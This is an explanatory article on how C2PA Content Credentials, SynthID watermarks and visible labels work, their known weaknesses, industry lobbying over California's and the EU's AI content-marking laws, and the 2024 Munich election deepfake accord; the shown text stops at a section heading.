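# The tech industry's preference for provenance standards such as C2PA over mandatory AI labels

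## How signed provenance records, watermarks and labels work

Large technology companies and their trade associations have mostly asked lawmakers to rely on provenance standards that industry writes, chiefly the Content Credentials of the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA). They have also mostly asked lawmakers to keep detailed rules on marking or labelling AI-generated content out of the law. Since August 2026, both the European Union and California have had binding rules that companies can meet largely with these standards, so the debate is now about who must mark content, how they must do it, and who checks.

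Provenance is a record of where a piece of media came from and what people or programs have done to it since. Adobe, The New York Times and Twitter founded the Content Authenticity Initiative (CAI) in 2019 to promote such records. WITNESS's *Launch of the Content Authenticity Initiative White Paper* (2020) names Microsoft, the BBC, the Canadian broadcaster CBC and the image-verification company Truepic as members of its working group. WITNESS, a human rights organisation that helps people document abuses on video, was also a member. Microsoft and the BBC also ran Project Origin, a venture to confirm that news reports reached their audience unaltered. C2PA united the two efforts in 2021, published a draft specification that year and released version 1.0 in January 2022.

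C2PA writes the technical standard, keeps the list of trusted signers and certifies products. "Content Credentials" is the public name for records made to that standard. C2PA (2025) reports more than 300 member organisations and individuals, under a steering committee of 11. The CAI, which Adobe leads, recruits adopters and publishes free software, including Verify, a website where anyone can inspect a file.

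Microsoft's part of this work began as a way to vouch for authentic news, and disclosure of AI-generated content came later, according to the Microsoft staff report *Media Integrity and Authentication* (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026). That history explains a lot about the design, which is much better at helping honest sources identify themselves than at exposing dishonest ones.

### One photograph, from camera to reader

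When a camera creates a C2PA record for a press photograph, it first runs the image through a hash function, which turns any file into a short string of characters. Changing a single pixel produces a different string. The camera stores this string, called a hash, in a statement called the hard binding, and adds other statements about the time, the lens and perhaps the place. C2PA calls these statements "assertions". Its specification defines 20 standard assertions but requires only two in every record: the hard binding and a list of actions, such as "created" or "edited".

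The camera then hashes the assertions, collects the hashes in a structure called the claim, and signs the claim with a private key. The assertions, claim and signature make up the manifest, which the camera writes into the image file. The signature comes with a certificate in which a certificate authority vouches for the holder of the key, much as certificate authorities do for bank websites. The camera can also get a time stamp from an outside service as evidence that the signed file existed at that moment.

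When the photographer crops the picture and lightens the sky, the bytes change and the camera's hash no longer matches. The editing program writes a new manifest with a fresh hash and a list of the edits, and refers to the camera's version as an "ingredient". It checks the camera's manifest before signing and records the result. Each later program that supports the standard can add its own manifest in the same way.

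To verify a manifest, a reader's software checks that the signature matches the claim and that the claim matches the assertions. It also recomputes the picture's hash and compares it with the stored one, then checks whether the signer's certificate leads back to an authority on C2PA's trust list. A manifest can pass the cryptographic checks and still not count as "trusted" if the certificate does not lead back to a listed authority.

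It therefore matters a good deal who keeps the list. C2PA established an official one with version 2.0 of its specification in January 2024, and now decides which authorities and products qualify through a conformance programme that opened in June 2025. The World Privacy Forum's *Privacy, Identity and Trust in C2PA*, a review by a non-profit research group that finished its technical research in May 2025, found that C2PA had not published the criteria for the temporary list then in use. C2PA has since published the programme's certificate policy and security requirements.

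When an image generator makes the picture, the chain begins with the generator's manifest. Its "created" action has a field named digitalSourceType, where the value trainedAlgorithmicMedia means that a trained model produced the content. A platform can read this one field to decide whether to show users an "AI-generated" notice. The field contains whatever the signer entered, and no step in the procedure checks the picture itself for traces of AI.

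### SynthID: a signal in the content itself

The great practical weakness of a manifest is that it sits in the file next to the image data and can be separated from it. A screenshot copies only the pixels, and many upload systems discard the manifest. C2PA acknowledges in its security documentation that the design does not protect against complete removal. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes that a manifest provides evidence when present, but a missing one is not evidence either way.

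An invisible watermark goes into the pixels, sound or words themselves. Google DeepMind's SynthID is a family of such watermarks, and *SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) describes the version for images. A neural network, the encoder, alters a finished image too slightly for people to notice. A matching network, the decoder, scores an image for the presence of the watermark. It can also extract a short code, for instance to tell one customer's output from another's. Because the encoder works on finished images, it can be used with any image generator. By October 2025 Google had marked more than ten billion images and video frames this way.

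DeepMind's team sets the cut-off for the decoder's score by comparing each new image with two reference sets, one of unmarked images and one of marked images. They calculate the share of unmarked reference images that score at least as high as the new image, after adding one to both the count and the total. If that share is very small, it is implausible that the image is unmarked, and the system reports a watermark. The same calculation with the marked set shows whether it is implausible that the image is marked. The system can abstain when the evidence is inconclusive, which lets the operator limit both false alarms and missed watermarks.

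The most often cited accuracy figure for SynthID is a detection rate of 99.72% at a false positive rate of 0.1%. It comes from DeepMind's own test of SynthID-O, a variant that Google offers to partner companies. DeepMind altered 10,000 photographs in 30 everyday ways, such as compression, rotation, filters and overlaid text, each at its most severe setting. Detection fell to 98.06% on combinations of alterations, the hardest category. The best competing method in the comparison had an overall detection rate of 83.37%.

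A false positive rate of 0.1% means about 1,000 wrong flags for every million unmarked pictures. If only one picture in a thousand on a platform carried the watermark, roughly half of all flags would be wrong. An operator can reduce false flags by choosing a stricter cut-off, but will then miss more watermarked pictures. The test covered ordinary handling but not deliberate attacks. Gowal and colleagues write that perfect security is impossible and that they aim to make attacks difficult for people who cannot see inside the system. Young and colleagues cite the winning entry in a 2024 watermark-removal contest, which erased other invisible watermarks almost completely with little damage to the images.

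A positive result is strong evidence that the picture passed through a generator that uses SynthID. A negative result is little evidence that a human made it, because the picture may come from a generator without the watermark, or somebody may have removed the signal. Neither result is evidence about whether the scene took place.

### Why companies combine the two, and where labels differ

A manifest holds a detailed history and reveals tampering, but it is easily lost. A watermark survives most handling but holds very little data. SynthID-O's code, for example, is 136 bits (17 bytes) long. C2PA's standard allows a watermark to carry an identifier for a copy of the manifest stored online, so software that finds a picture without its manifest can look it up. If that fails, the software can search by fingerprint, a summary computed from the picture's appearance, though C2PA advises that a person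 review these matches because they are approximate. *Seeing Is No Longer Believing* (2026) notes that OpenAI already pairs manifests with SynthID.

A visible label addresses people, while the other two address software.

| | Manifest | Invisible watermark | Visible label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where it sits | In the file, or in an online store | In the pixels, sound or words | On the content, or beside it on the screen |
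| What it can convey | Signer, tools, edits, time | A match with one watermarking system, plus a short code | Usually a phrase or an icon |
| Who can read it | Anyone with software that supports the standard | Whoever has access to the matching detector | Anyone who looks |
| How it gets lost | Upload, screenshot, conversion | Deliberate removal, very heavy editing | Cropping, AI erasing tools, reposting elsewhere |

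Lawmakers can impose a marking duty, which obliges a company to embed a machine-readable signal, or a labelling duty, which obliges somebody to show people a notice. Young and colleagues are sceptical of marks stamped visibly on the content. Novices can remove them with common AI tools, forgers can add them to genuine photographs, and a reader who trusts the stamp may never look at the more reliable record underneath. Microsoft co-founded C2PA and has an interest in this conclusion, but the ease of removal is hard to dispute. Machine-readable signals, however, inform nobody until a program reads them and displays the result. A law that requires only the signal leaves that step to the platforms.

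### What a valid signature does not prove

A signature that passes every check ties a set of statements to a key and a file, but it does not make the statements true. C2PA says that its standard does not determine whether provenance data is true. A correctly signed photograph can still have a false caption or show a staged event.

In *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026) dispute that the system delivers even the narrow guarantee. The team comes from the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, the firm Hacker Factor and the US National Security Agency. In their April 2026 summary, they argue that the specifications make only two security claims: that validators (the checking programs) can detect tampering with the credentials, and that they can detect changes to certain parts of the file. The second claim is weak because a signer may declare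 an "exclusion range", a stretch of the file that the hash does not cover.

They name three further goals that any such system should meet. The signing device and the validator should agree on the time stamp, different validators should reach the same verdict on the same file, and a change to any part of the file should show up. By their account C2PA fails on all five counts, and they give examples:

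- A photographer, Adam Horshack, got a Nikon Z6 III to sign an AI image. Nikon revoked the camera's certificate in late 2025, yet months later Adobe's inspection tool still reported the signature as valid, while another certified tool called it invalid. Neither mentioned the revocation.
- Google's Pixel 10 Pro stored location data in the exclusion range. The team changed the location in a signed picture, and a certified validator displayed the false one without complaint.
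- Nothing in the signed data refers to the time stamp, so an attacker can swap it for another.
- A picture from a pilot programme of Arizona's Secretary of State passed validation in January 2025 and failed a year later, though nobody had touched the file.

C2PA addresses the Arizona case with trusted time stamps, which keep a manifest valid after the certificate expires. Signers can add a time stamp later, as long as the certificate is still valid. But time stamps are optional, and the researchers managed to replace one.

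The two sides disagree most clearly about certification. C2PA says its conformance programme is transparent and holds product makers to account. In their full study, Golaszewski and colleagues examined an early version of the programme and found that it certified products without technical review. They credit C2PA and Google with fixing some problems. Version 2.3 of the specification and the Pixel 10 Pro adopted several of their suggestions, but version 2.4, from April 2026, adopted none. They call C2PA a promising idea but say nobody should rely on it yet for journalism, financial disclosures or legal evidence.

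A signed manifest can mislead without anyone breaking the cryptography. Nemecek, He and colleagues (2026), in *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking*, generated 500 images with the model Stable Diffusion XL and embedded an invisible watermark from Meta in each. They then signed each image with two different manifests. The accurate one declared a trained model as the source. The misleading one listed an edit in a photo editor and omitted the digitalSourceType field, as the specification permits. All 500 misleading manifests passed the cryptographic check. The team tried one of these images on the CAI's Verify site, which described it as human-edited. The site also warned that it did not recognise the issuer, because the researchers had made their own certificate, but a certificate from a listed authority would remove that warning.

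They propose reading both signals and comparing them. A program that did this sorted all 3,500 test files correctly, including 1,500 that the team had compressed, cropped or put through a simulated screenshot. The perfect score was partly due to a sturdy watermark and a laboratory setting in which the researchers controlled both the marking and the detection. Outside the laboratory, a validator would need access to every company's detector. Young and colleagues warn against opening detectors to the public without extra safeguards, because attackers can query them repeatedly until an altered picture gets past them.

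### What Microsoft's report recommends

Young and colleagues accept that manifests, watermarks and fingerprints are each fallible alone, so they examined 60 possible outcomes of checking all three together. Twenty of these justify high confidence, because either the file contains a valid manifest whose hash matches or a watermark leads to a stored manifest whose hash matches. The report therefore recommends that AI companies pair signed manifests with invisible watermarks, and that public tools consider showing only high-confidence results. It reserves fingerprints for forensic work.

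When a social media platform recompresses a picture, it changes the picture's bytes. A watermark may well still recover the lost manifest, but the manifest's hash no longer matches the picture. Under the report's rules, that is a low-confidence result, unsuitable for public display. Pairing a watermark with a manifest helps most when somebody has removed the manifest without changing the picture data.

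It also does not fully close the gap that Nemecek and colleagues found. In Microsoft's sequence of checks, the software can stop once it finds a valid manifest with a matching hash, without reading the watermark, so an AI image with a misleading but properly signed manifest would pass. To guard against false statements, the report relies on better vetting of signers and on certificates that show how secure the signing device is. It rates signing in a well-run data centre far above signing on a personal computer, whose owner can tamper with the program that writes the manifest.

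The report also describes the reverse trick, in which someone makes a trivial change to a genuine photograph with an AI tool so that the resulting record marks the whole picture as AI-made. Young and colleagues suggest showing readers where in the image the edit occurred, with a thumbnail of the original, which a bare "AI" label cannot do.

### The privacy objection

A system that records who made a file, when and with what tools can expose people who have reasons to stay anonymous. WITNESS, which takes part in the project and supports provenance technology, has raised this risk. WITNESS (2022) welcomed the option of anonymous or pseudonymous signing in version 1.0 of the specification. In July 2026 it expressed much more concern in *C2PA Content Credentials and the Surveillance Risk*, a report built on seven scenarios of misuse.

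One of them, which Techdirt's *How AI Watermark Mandates Could Unmask Journalists Who Never Touched AI* quotes at length, concerns an invented documentary filmmaker. She enters her name when she installs her editing software. By default, the program uses an identity extension to C2PA to attach her account details to every file she exports, and the setting to turn this off is in an advanced menu she has never opened. She sends footage of a labour dispute to a press freedom group, thinking she is anonymous, but the file includes her name. WITNESS adds that someone could build a profile from many individually harmless files, and that checking a file may leave a log of who checked it, when and from where.

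C2PA's reply is that disclosure is a choice. Under its guiding principles, as WITNESS has presented them, the specifications must not require anyone's identity and must let creators remove sensitive information. Most assertions are optional, and creators can redact many of those they have included. But the World Privacy Forum found that nobody can redact the list of actions and that a redaction leaves a visible trace. More importantly, C2PA cannot make software companies follow its privacy guidance, so a product's defaults may matter more than the options in the standard. Creators can leave credentials off, but readers and platforms may come to distrust files without them.

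Some of the exposure comes from the certificates. Paquin (2026) explains in *Privacy for C2PA signers* that anyone can link two files signed with the same certificate, even if it contains no name. Google's Pixel 10 avoids this by using a new certificate for each picture, but the authority that issued them can still recognise every one. Paquin, who also worked on the Microsoft report, has built prototypes that hide the signer from the issuer too, but current validators cannot process them.

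C2PA made checks for revoked certificates optional to protect privacy. The permitted method sends the certificate authority a query about a particular certificate, which can reveal who is looking at what. Because the check is optional, the Nikon forgery could keep its valid status. Golaszewski and colleagues propose that validators instead download a complete list of revoked certificates, which would reveal less about the reader, but the specification forbids such lists.

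## What the industry asked of lawmakers in California and Brussels

Two bills on AI-generated content came before the California legislature in 2024, and technology companies took differing positions on them. The broader one, AB 3211 by Assembly member Buffy Wicks, would have required AI companies to record in a file's metadata that AI had made or significantly altered the content, and large social media platforms to label such content. TechRepublic reported in August 2024 that OpenAI, Microsoft and Adobe had written letters supporting the bill. Adobe had also given technical advice.

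In April BSA, a software trade group whose members include Microsoft and Adobe, had objected to the same bill, complaining about the range of content companies would have to mark, the duty to supply tools for checking the marks, and a reporting system it called "unworkable". Legislators then amended the bill several times, and according to TechRepublic the changes seemed to have settled the companies' concerns. One amended version, reproduced in LegiScan's *Bill Text*, required the marks that cameras add to be compatible with widely used industry standards. Microsoft and Adobe had helped to write such a standard. The bill still died on the Senate floor, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *California AI Transparency Act* (2025), an analysis of its successor.

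The narrower bill, SB 942 by Senator Josh Becker, became law in 2024 as the California AI Transparency Act. It required AI providers with more than a million monthly visitors or users to put a hidden mark in pictures, video and audio, offer a free public tool to detect it, and let users choose whether to add a visible label. The statute calls the hidden mark a "latent disclosure" and the visible label a "manifest disclosure", a term unrelated to the C2PA manifest. California has therefore never required AI providers to label content visibly, and legislators have since repealed the requirement to offer users that option.

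### The fight over AB 853

In 2025 Wicks tried again with AB 853, which extended Becker's law to large platforms, to websites that offer AI models for download, and to makers of cameras, phones and voice recorders. The trade associations TechNet, the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) and the Consumer Technology Association opposed it. The image-verification company Truepic supported it.

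TechNet's *Floor Alert*, sent on behalf of a coalition, urged legislators to vote against the bill. TechNet argued that C2PA was still developing its standards and that rigid mandates could undermine that work. It also objected that SB 942 had not yet taken effect, that the rules for cameras would raise prices for little benefit, and that the bill did not settle who was liable once somebody altered a file.

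By then the bill had already shrunk considerably. The July version covered web browsers and advertising networks. It required phones to show an indicator whenever they added provenance data, made manufacturers open their secure hardware to other companies' apps, and banned tools whose main purpose was to strip the marks. None of this is in the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 853* (2025), which the governor signed on 13 October 2025. The California Assembly's *Concurrence in Senate Amendments* (2025), the last analysis before the final vote, also lists new dates of 2027 for platforms and 2028 for device makers, and a move in the start of SB 942 from January to August 2026 to match the EU. TechNet thanked Wicks for the delays but still opposed the bill.

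### SB 1000 and the end of the visible label

Becker's 2026 bill, SB 1000, gave the industry much more of what it wanted. It dropped the duty to offer a visible label and required hidden marks to be compliant or interoperable with "widely recognized industry standards". *California AI Transparency Act* (2026), a June analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, lists TechNet's position as "support if amended". TechNet welcomed the shift away from visible labels, which it called unfeasible. It asked for an exemption for business customers, more freedom to use data from the checking tools, and rules making companies that license a model directly responsible for their own compliance.

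Lawmakers granted roughly one of the three requests. Under the final text, a licensee that breaks a model's marking function has 96 hours after a notice to repair it or stop using the model, and the original provider has no duty to monitor licensees. The text contains no general exemption for business customers, and providers may still use personal data from the tools only where strictly necessary.

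The Assembly passed the final version of SB 1000 by 72 votes to 0. CalMatters (2026), a news organisation that tracks California bills, lists TechNet as a supporter and shows no opponents. The bill became law on 30 September 2026 and took effect immediately, ending the duty to offer a visible label after about two months.

*California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, explains that the bill also extended the Act to any publicly accessible generator, however few users it has. The bill removed the exemption for film, television and streaming services, leaving only the one for video games.

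One objection came from Disability Rights California, a group outside the industry. It pointed out that some people with conditions such as ALS speak through AI voice tools, and that a mark on their speech could misrepresent it as synthetic and reveal a disability. Becker would not grant a permanent exemption, fearing that others would abuse it, but the final law exempts assistive systems until 2029.

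### What California now requires

| From | Who | What they must do |
|---|---|---|
| 2 August 2026 | AI providers (of any size since 30 September) | Put a hidden mark in pictures, video and audio, and provide a free tool to check for it |
| 1 January 2027 | Social media, file-sharing and mass messaging platforms and search engines with more than 2 million monthly users | Detect standard provenance data, tell users about it, let them inspect it, and not knowingly strip it |
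| 1 January 2027 | Websites that offer AI models for download | Not knowingly offer a model that leaves out the marks |
| 1 January 2028 | Makers of cameras, phones and recorders, for new devices | Add provenance data by default and give users a choice about it |

The penalty is $5,000 per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation for providers, platforms and device makers. If a court counted one violation a day, a company that broke the law for a year would owe about $1.8 million, which is very little for a large developer.

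The hidden mark must include the provider, the system and its version, the time, a unique identifier, and whether the system created or altered the content. It must also be "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove", as far as technically feasible. A C2PA manifest alone is too easily lost to meet that requirement, so a cautious provider will probably add an invisible watermark.

A second amendment, AB 2713, became law on 30 September (CalMatters, 2026). Under it, platforms need not act on provenance data that falls outside widely adopted specifications from an established standards body. This probably excludes a watermark that only its owner's detector can read. The amended law may therefore push AI companies to embed a signal that platforms have no duty to look for.

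### The EU's two duties and the voluntary Code

The EU's AI Act separates marking from labelling more clearly. According to the European Commission, Article 50(2) requires providers of generative AI systems to mark pictures, audio, video and, unlike in California, text. Article 50(4) requires "deployers", the organisations that use such systems, to label deepfakes (realistic pictures, sound or video that people could mistake for authentic) and AI-written text that informs the public on matters of public interest. Such text needs no label if a person has reviewed it and somebody takes editorial responsibility for it.

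Both duties began on 2 August 2026. Systems already on the market had until 2 December to comply with the marking duty, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

In Brussels, the industry focused mainly on the Code of Practice, which sets out how companies can meet these duties. In *AI Act’s Transparency Code Risks User Fatigue and Technical Deadlock, Roundtable Concludes* (2025), published in December, soon after drafting began, CCIA Europe warned that excessive labelling would cause "banner blindness" and asked the drafters not to prescribe particular technologies. Experts at its roundtable added that no single technique produces watermarks that are both hard to remove and easy to detect across different systems.

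The drafters agreed that no single technique was good enough and that companies should use several. Jones Day's *European Commission Publishes Final Code of Practice* (2026) reports that the Code of 10 June calls for at least two layers of machine-readable marking where necessary. IPTC, a technical standards body for the news industry, describes the layers as digitally signed metadata and an invisible watermark, with fingerprinting or logging optional. The Code does not name C2PA, but IPTC considers it the only technology that fits the Code's description of signed metadata.

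Signatories also promise to offer free detection and, as far as feasible, to preserve existing marks in material that users feed into their systems. By 2 February 2027 they must adopt a common way to identify which company's detector to use for a given file. That would remove one obstacle to comparing manifests with watermarks outside the laboratory.

Signing the Code is voluntary, but the duties in Article 50 apply whether or not a company signs. Signatories can rely on the Code to demonstrate compliance, while other companies must convince national authorities that their own methods are adequate. The European Commission (2026) listed 266 signatories on 18 November. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI have signed the section on marking. Adobe, which leads the CAI, is not on the list, nor are Amazon, Apple, Midjourney or xAI.

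None of the six big developers that signed the marking section has signed the section on visible labels. Their absence may mean little, because the labels section is written for organisations that publish AI content, and its signatories are mostly media companies, agencies and other businesses. But it is consistent with the preference the developers and their associations have shown elsewhere. In *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency*, Massin (2026) announced Google's signature but complained that overlapping labels and legal disclosures could confuse people.

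Companies can use much the same engineering in both jurisdictions. The chairs of the working group that wrote the EU marking rules say California's law helped them define those rules and that the two are aligned (Office of Senator Josh Becker, *California's Landmark AI Transparency Law Took Effect August 1*, 2026).

China has gone further, requiring AI services since September 2025 to put visible labels on content that might mislead people and hidden labels in the file's metadata. Platforms must check uploads for the hidden label and show users a notice. A bill introduced in the US House of Representatives in April 2026 is closer to the industry's position because it would give a safe harbour to companies that follow approved industry guidelines. The bill will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

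### The case for a legal duty

Analysts for the California Assembly describe content authentication as three steps: AI tools mark their output as artificial, recording devices mark theirs as real, and platforms show people the marks. Each step is of little use without the others. Platforms have little reason to display marks that few files carry, and camera makers have little reason to add them until platforms display them. A law can require all of these companies to act by a set date.

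The analysts also argue that cameras are a good place to intervene. Only a limited number of companies make cameras and phones, so the state can realistically check on them, whereas anyone can run an open-source image generator. Platform rules save readers from having to find a detection tool and test each picture themselves.

Consumer Reports, which tests products and campaigns for consumers, told the Senate Judiciary Committee that AB 853 would speed up the adoption of voluntary standards such as C2PA's. TechNet expected the mandate to hinder those standards.

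### How the industry's objections hold up

TechNet was right that the law can fall behind the technology. Becker himself said in 2026 that SB 942, then less than two years old, did not accurately describe the leading methods. The security flaws that Golaszewski and colleagues found are another reason not to fix the details of C2PA in statute. But AB 853 and SB 1000 refer to whatever standards are widely adopted or recognised, without naming a version or format, so the duty can change as the standards do. The Consumer Technology Association, which warned that AB 853 "risks freezing innovation in place", had already published its own standard for detecting and labelling AI media. The more serious drawback of the legislature's solution is that C2PA, whose members include companies the law regulates, now has a large influence on what the law requires.

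Label fatigue is a weaker argument, at least against these laws. It does not apply to hidden marks, which people don't see. The spell-checked email that CCIA Europe gives as an example would not need a label under Article 50(4), and according to the AI Act's preamble, the marking duty should not cover tools that mainly assist with standard editing. California also exempts minor changes such as cropping and colour correction. CCIA Europe's statement gives no evidence of how many labels it takes before people stop noticing them.

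Becker's better reason for dropping the visible label was that if some content carries one, people may assume that everything else is authentic. ForensicVB, a company that supported SB 1000, said that offenders reportedly label real images of child abuse as AI-generated so that investigators will look elsewhere first, though it cited those reports only second-hand. The California Initiative for Technology and Democracy, the advocacy group that sponsored AB 853, replied that visible labels are the easiest way for consumers to learn where content came from, and that in most cases this outweighs the risk of misleading them. Neither side gave the committees any measurements, so the legislature abolished the option largely because the arguments against it were plausible.

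The Center for Data Innovation, a Washington think tank, made the fullest case for the voluntary approach in a 2024 report. The Center is part of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, which receives funding from large technology companies. It argued that mandates aimed at AI content will not stop people who set out to deceive, and proposed voluntary labels for all content, however it was made. The objection is true, but it applies just as much to voluntary standards. Covering all content is sensible, because honest photographers can then identify their work even if forgers never mark theirs. California's camera rule applies the same idea by law.

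Lawmakers have tried to make evasion harder. From 2027, websites may not knowingly offer models that leave out the marks, and SB 1000 dropped the user threshold partly to reach people who modify open-source systems. But someone who runs an altered model at home can still produce unmarked pictures. The law firm Crowell & Moring warned that people might trust the detection tools too much, which would help more sophisticated deceivers. This risk applies to voluntary tools as well as compulsory ones.

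TechNet's 2025 objection about liability was fair, and legislators have since addressed part of it. A platform breaks the stripping rule only if it acts knowingly, and an AI provider need not investigate what its licensees do. TechNet's main remaining concern is that a provider could be liable for business customers' content that it neither controlled nor knew about. But the provider's central duty is to build marking into its own system, which it can do without knowing what any customer makes.

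TechNet's alert gave no figures for the cost of the device rules. Google's Pixel 10 and some Nikon cameras already sign their pictures, so makers of expensive devices can evidently bear the cost. The definition also covers voice recorders, and specialised business equipment may be harder to adapt. The law partly allows for this by covering only models first produced for sale in California from 2028 and requiring compliance only as far as technically feasible, but it makes no exception for cost.

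## The 2024 Munich accord on election deepfakes

Neither California's nor the EU's marking requirement was in force during the 2024 elections. On 16 February 2024, 20 technology companies announced a voluntary pledge, the Tech Accord to Combat Deceptive Use of AI in 2024 Elections, at the Munich Security Conference, an annual meeting of political and military leaders. The accord is the clearest case of a voluntary commitment on provenance, and its text names both C2PA and SynthID.

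In July 2023, before the Munich accord, seven AI developers, including Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, made voluntary commitments to the White House. One was to develop technical ways, such as watermarks, to let users know when content was AI-generated. Microsoft, in *Meeting the moment* (2024), described the accord as building on those commitments. The Brennan Center (2024), a New York law and policy institute that works on elections, pointed out that half of the accord's 20 signatories had already made similar promises in 2023 and had since reported too little for anyone to judge whether they had kept them.

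By early 2024, deepfakes had already been used in elections. In January, robocalls with an AI imitation of President Biden's voice discouraged people from voting in New Hampshire's primary. Shortly before Slovakia's 2023 election, social media users had widely shared fake audio of a candidate discussing plans to raise beer prices and rig the vote. O'Brien and Swenson (2024) reported in *Tech giants sign voluntary accord to combat election deepfakes generated with AI* that the US telecoms regulator had confirmed that AI voices in robocalls were illegal, but that this did not cover fakes on social media or in campaign advertisements. Congress had passed no law on AI in politics.

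The first 20 signatories included makers of AI tools and the platforms where fakes spread. X's signing was a surprise because Elon Musk had sharply cut its moderation teams. Midjourney, which makes an image generator, was not among the first signatories. The Munich Security Conference later listed 27 signatories, after Gen, GitHub, Intuit, LG AI Research, NetApp, TrueMedia and Zefr joined. Microsoft owns both GitHub and LinkedIn, which signed separately, so the number slightly overstates the accord's breadth.

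### Which content the accord covered

The Munich Security Conference's *A Tech Accord to Combat Deceptive Use of AI in 2024 Elections* (2024) defines "Deceptive AI Election Content" as realistic audio, video or images, made with AI, that mislead people about how candidates, election officials or "other key stakeholders" look, sound or act, or that misinform voters about the time, place or method of voting. The definition leaves out text. The Brennan Center objected to this because people had already used chatbots to spread election misinformation. The definition also leaves out fakes made with ordinary editing tools, though the signatories acknowledged that these could serve the same purpose.

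The accord's definition of deceptive AI election content is narrow. An AI image of an unknown person stuffing ballots into a drop box shows no candidate or official and gives no false information about how to vote, so it probably falls outside the definition unless one reads "key stakeholders" very broadly. The New Hampshire robocall fits the definition, but the commitments to detect and respond to fakes applied only to content on the signatories' own online platforms, and no telephone company signed.

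The accord also excluded models and demonstrations meant for research or mainly for business customers, on the grounds that they pose different risks. The business exclusion could matter a good deal, because a company may license such a model and build a public product on it.

### How the wording limits the provenance commitments

One of the accord's seven goals is to attach provenance signals to content "where appropriate and technically feasible". In the even looser commitments that follow, signatories promised to support new ways of identifying AI-generated images or certifying authentic content. This work "could include" watermarks or signed metadata, with C2PA and SynthID as examples, but it could also consist of classifiers, programs that estimate from the content itself whether AI made it. A company could therefore honour this commitment without adopting C2PA or SynthID.

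The commitment closest to a marking duty was that companies would be "working toward" attaching machine-readable information, "as appropriate", to realistic AI-generated audio, video and images. Because "working toward" requires only effort, a company still testing its watermark in December 2024 would have met this commitment without marking a single file. "As appropriate" let each company decide which products and files to mark. The text contains no date or percentage that an outsider could use to show that a company had fallen short, whereas California's law lists what the hidden mark must include.

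The accord gave platforms similar latitude. They promised to try to detect deceptive content, which could mean reading provenance records or letting the public report fakes, and to try to address it "appropriately", perhaps by adding context. They did not promise to ban or remove deepfakes, or to put a visible label on all AI-generated content. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, defended this, saying that each company rightly had its own content policies and that nobody wanted to impose a straitjacket. Microsoft went further than the accord and said it would remove and ban such content on LinkedIn and its other services.

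All of these commitments ran only "through 2024".

### What the signatories reported

By September 2024, companies had taken concrete steps on provenance. In the AI Elections Accord's *Progress Update* (2024), TikTok reported that it had begun reading Content Credentials in May. That month, Meta began labeling images from other companies' generators when it detected shared industry signals. OpenAI joined C2PA's steering committee in May, and Meta joined in September.

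It is hard to tell how much of this the accord caused. Adobe's entry includes its part in founding the CAI in 2019, and Meta's includes a label and a watermark it introduced in 2023. OpenAI also counted its support for a mandate as progress on the voluntary pledge, listing its endorsement of the California Digital Content Provenance Standards, the failed bill AB 3211.

The most systematic review is the Brennan Center's *Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI* (2025), published a year after the signing. It drew on three opportunities that companies had to report:

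- A letter from Senator Mark Warner, then chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee. His office announced it in May 2024 in *Senate Intel Chairman Pushes Companies to Follow Through On Commitments*.
- The progress update on the accord's own website in September.
- A request from the Brennan Center itself in December.

The reviewers used each company's answers to give it one of three ratings on each of the accord's eight commitments: met, partly met, and not met or not reported. They accepted the answers as true. A company's overall score on each commitment was its best rating from the three rounds.

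Eighty-five percent of the signatories gave Warner some information. Fewer than half used either of the other two channels, and only 12 answered the Brennan Center. ElevenLabs, Google, LG AI Research, Microsoft, OpenAI and TikTok responded all three times. Companies addressed 66.4% of the eight commitments on average across the three rounds, and only 75% even in their replies to Warner.

These figures measure companies' reporting, not their conduct. According to the method appendix of the Brennan Center's *How Tech Companies Performed on Their Promises to Protect Elections from AI* (2025), companies received 65.5% of the "not met" ratings for filing no report and the other 34.5% for omitting a commitment from a report, so none of these ratings reflects an observed breach.

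Some of the individual scores in the Brennan Center's evaluation sheets (2025) are odd. Anthropic earned only a partial rating on the technology commitment, in part because it mentioned no tool for identifying where content came from. But Anthropic offers no models that generate images, video or audio, the only content the accord covered. Amazon's rating on the same commitment rose from partly met to met after it told the Brennan Center about C2PA-based metadata in its image generator Nova Canvas. Amazon may well have made progress, but the evaluation was not designed to verify this, though anyone could have done so by generating an image and opening it in a C2PA validator.

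A company's failure to answer letters is some evidence that it fell short of the accord, since one of the eight commitments was transparency to the public. But a company could meet that commitment by publishing its policies alone.

### The critics and the defence

In 2024 the Brennan Center complained mainly that the pledges were unenforceable and that there was no way to gauge progress. It wanted monthly reports with figures, such as how much AI-generated content each company had removed and how many people worked on identifying it. In 2025 it added that the accord had no role for civil society groups and no way to audit companies' claims. It proposed that signatories to any future accord pay into a common fund for audits, supervised by independent experts.

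The best argument for the accord is speed. By Microsoft's count, more than 65 countries would vote between March and December 2024, and no legislature could have bound companies in all of them in time. The accord also brought together the AI developers that add marks and the platforms that have to read them, and these companies promised to share good practice and explore sharing detection tools. Microsoft did not present the accord as a substitute for law, writing that the world needed new laws on the problem and that nobody had elected any technology executive to lead a country.

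Speed explains why the companies signed a pledge instead of waiting for a statute, but not why the pledge had no reporting form. A form would have taken little time to write, and models for one already existed. Just Security's *The Munich Security Conference Provides an Opportunity to Improve* (2025) compares the accord unfavourably with the Santa Clara Principles, an established set of practices under which social media companies disclose figures on enforcement and the accuracy of their automated decisions.

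O'Brien and Swenson suggest that a likelier reason is the vague, non-binding commitments, which probably helped attract such a varied group. Firm metrics might have deterred some signatories, perhaps including X. But signing on those terms did not mean much. When Warner asked X about detection, the company replied that its safety teams "remain alert" to manipulation, but named no specific mechanism.

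### Why the 2024 elections did not settle the matter

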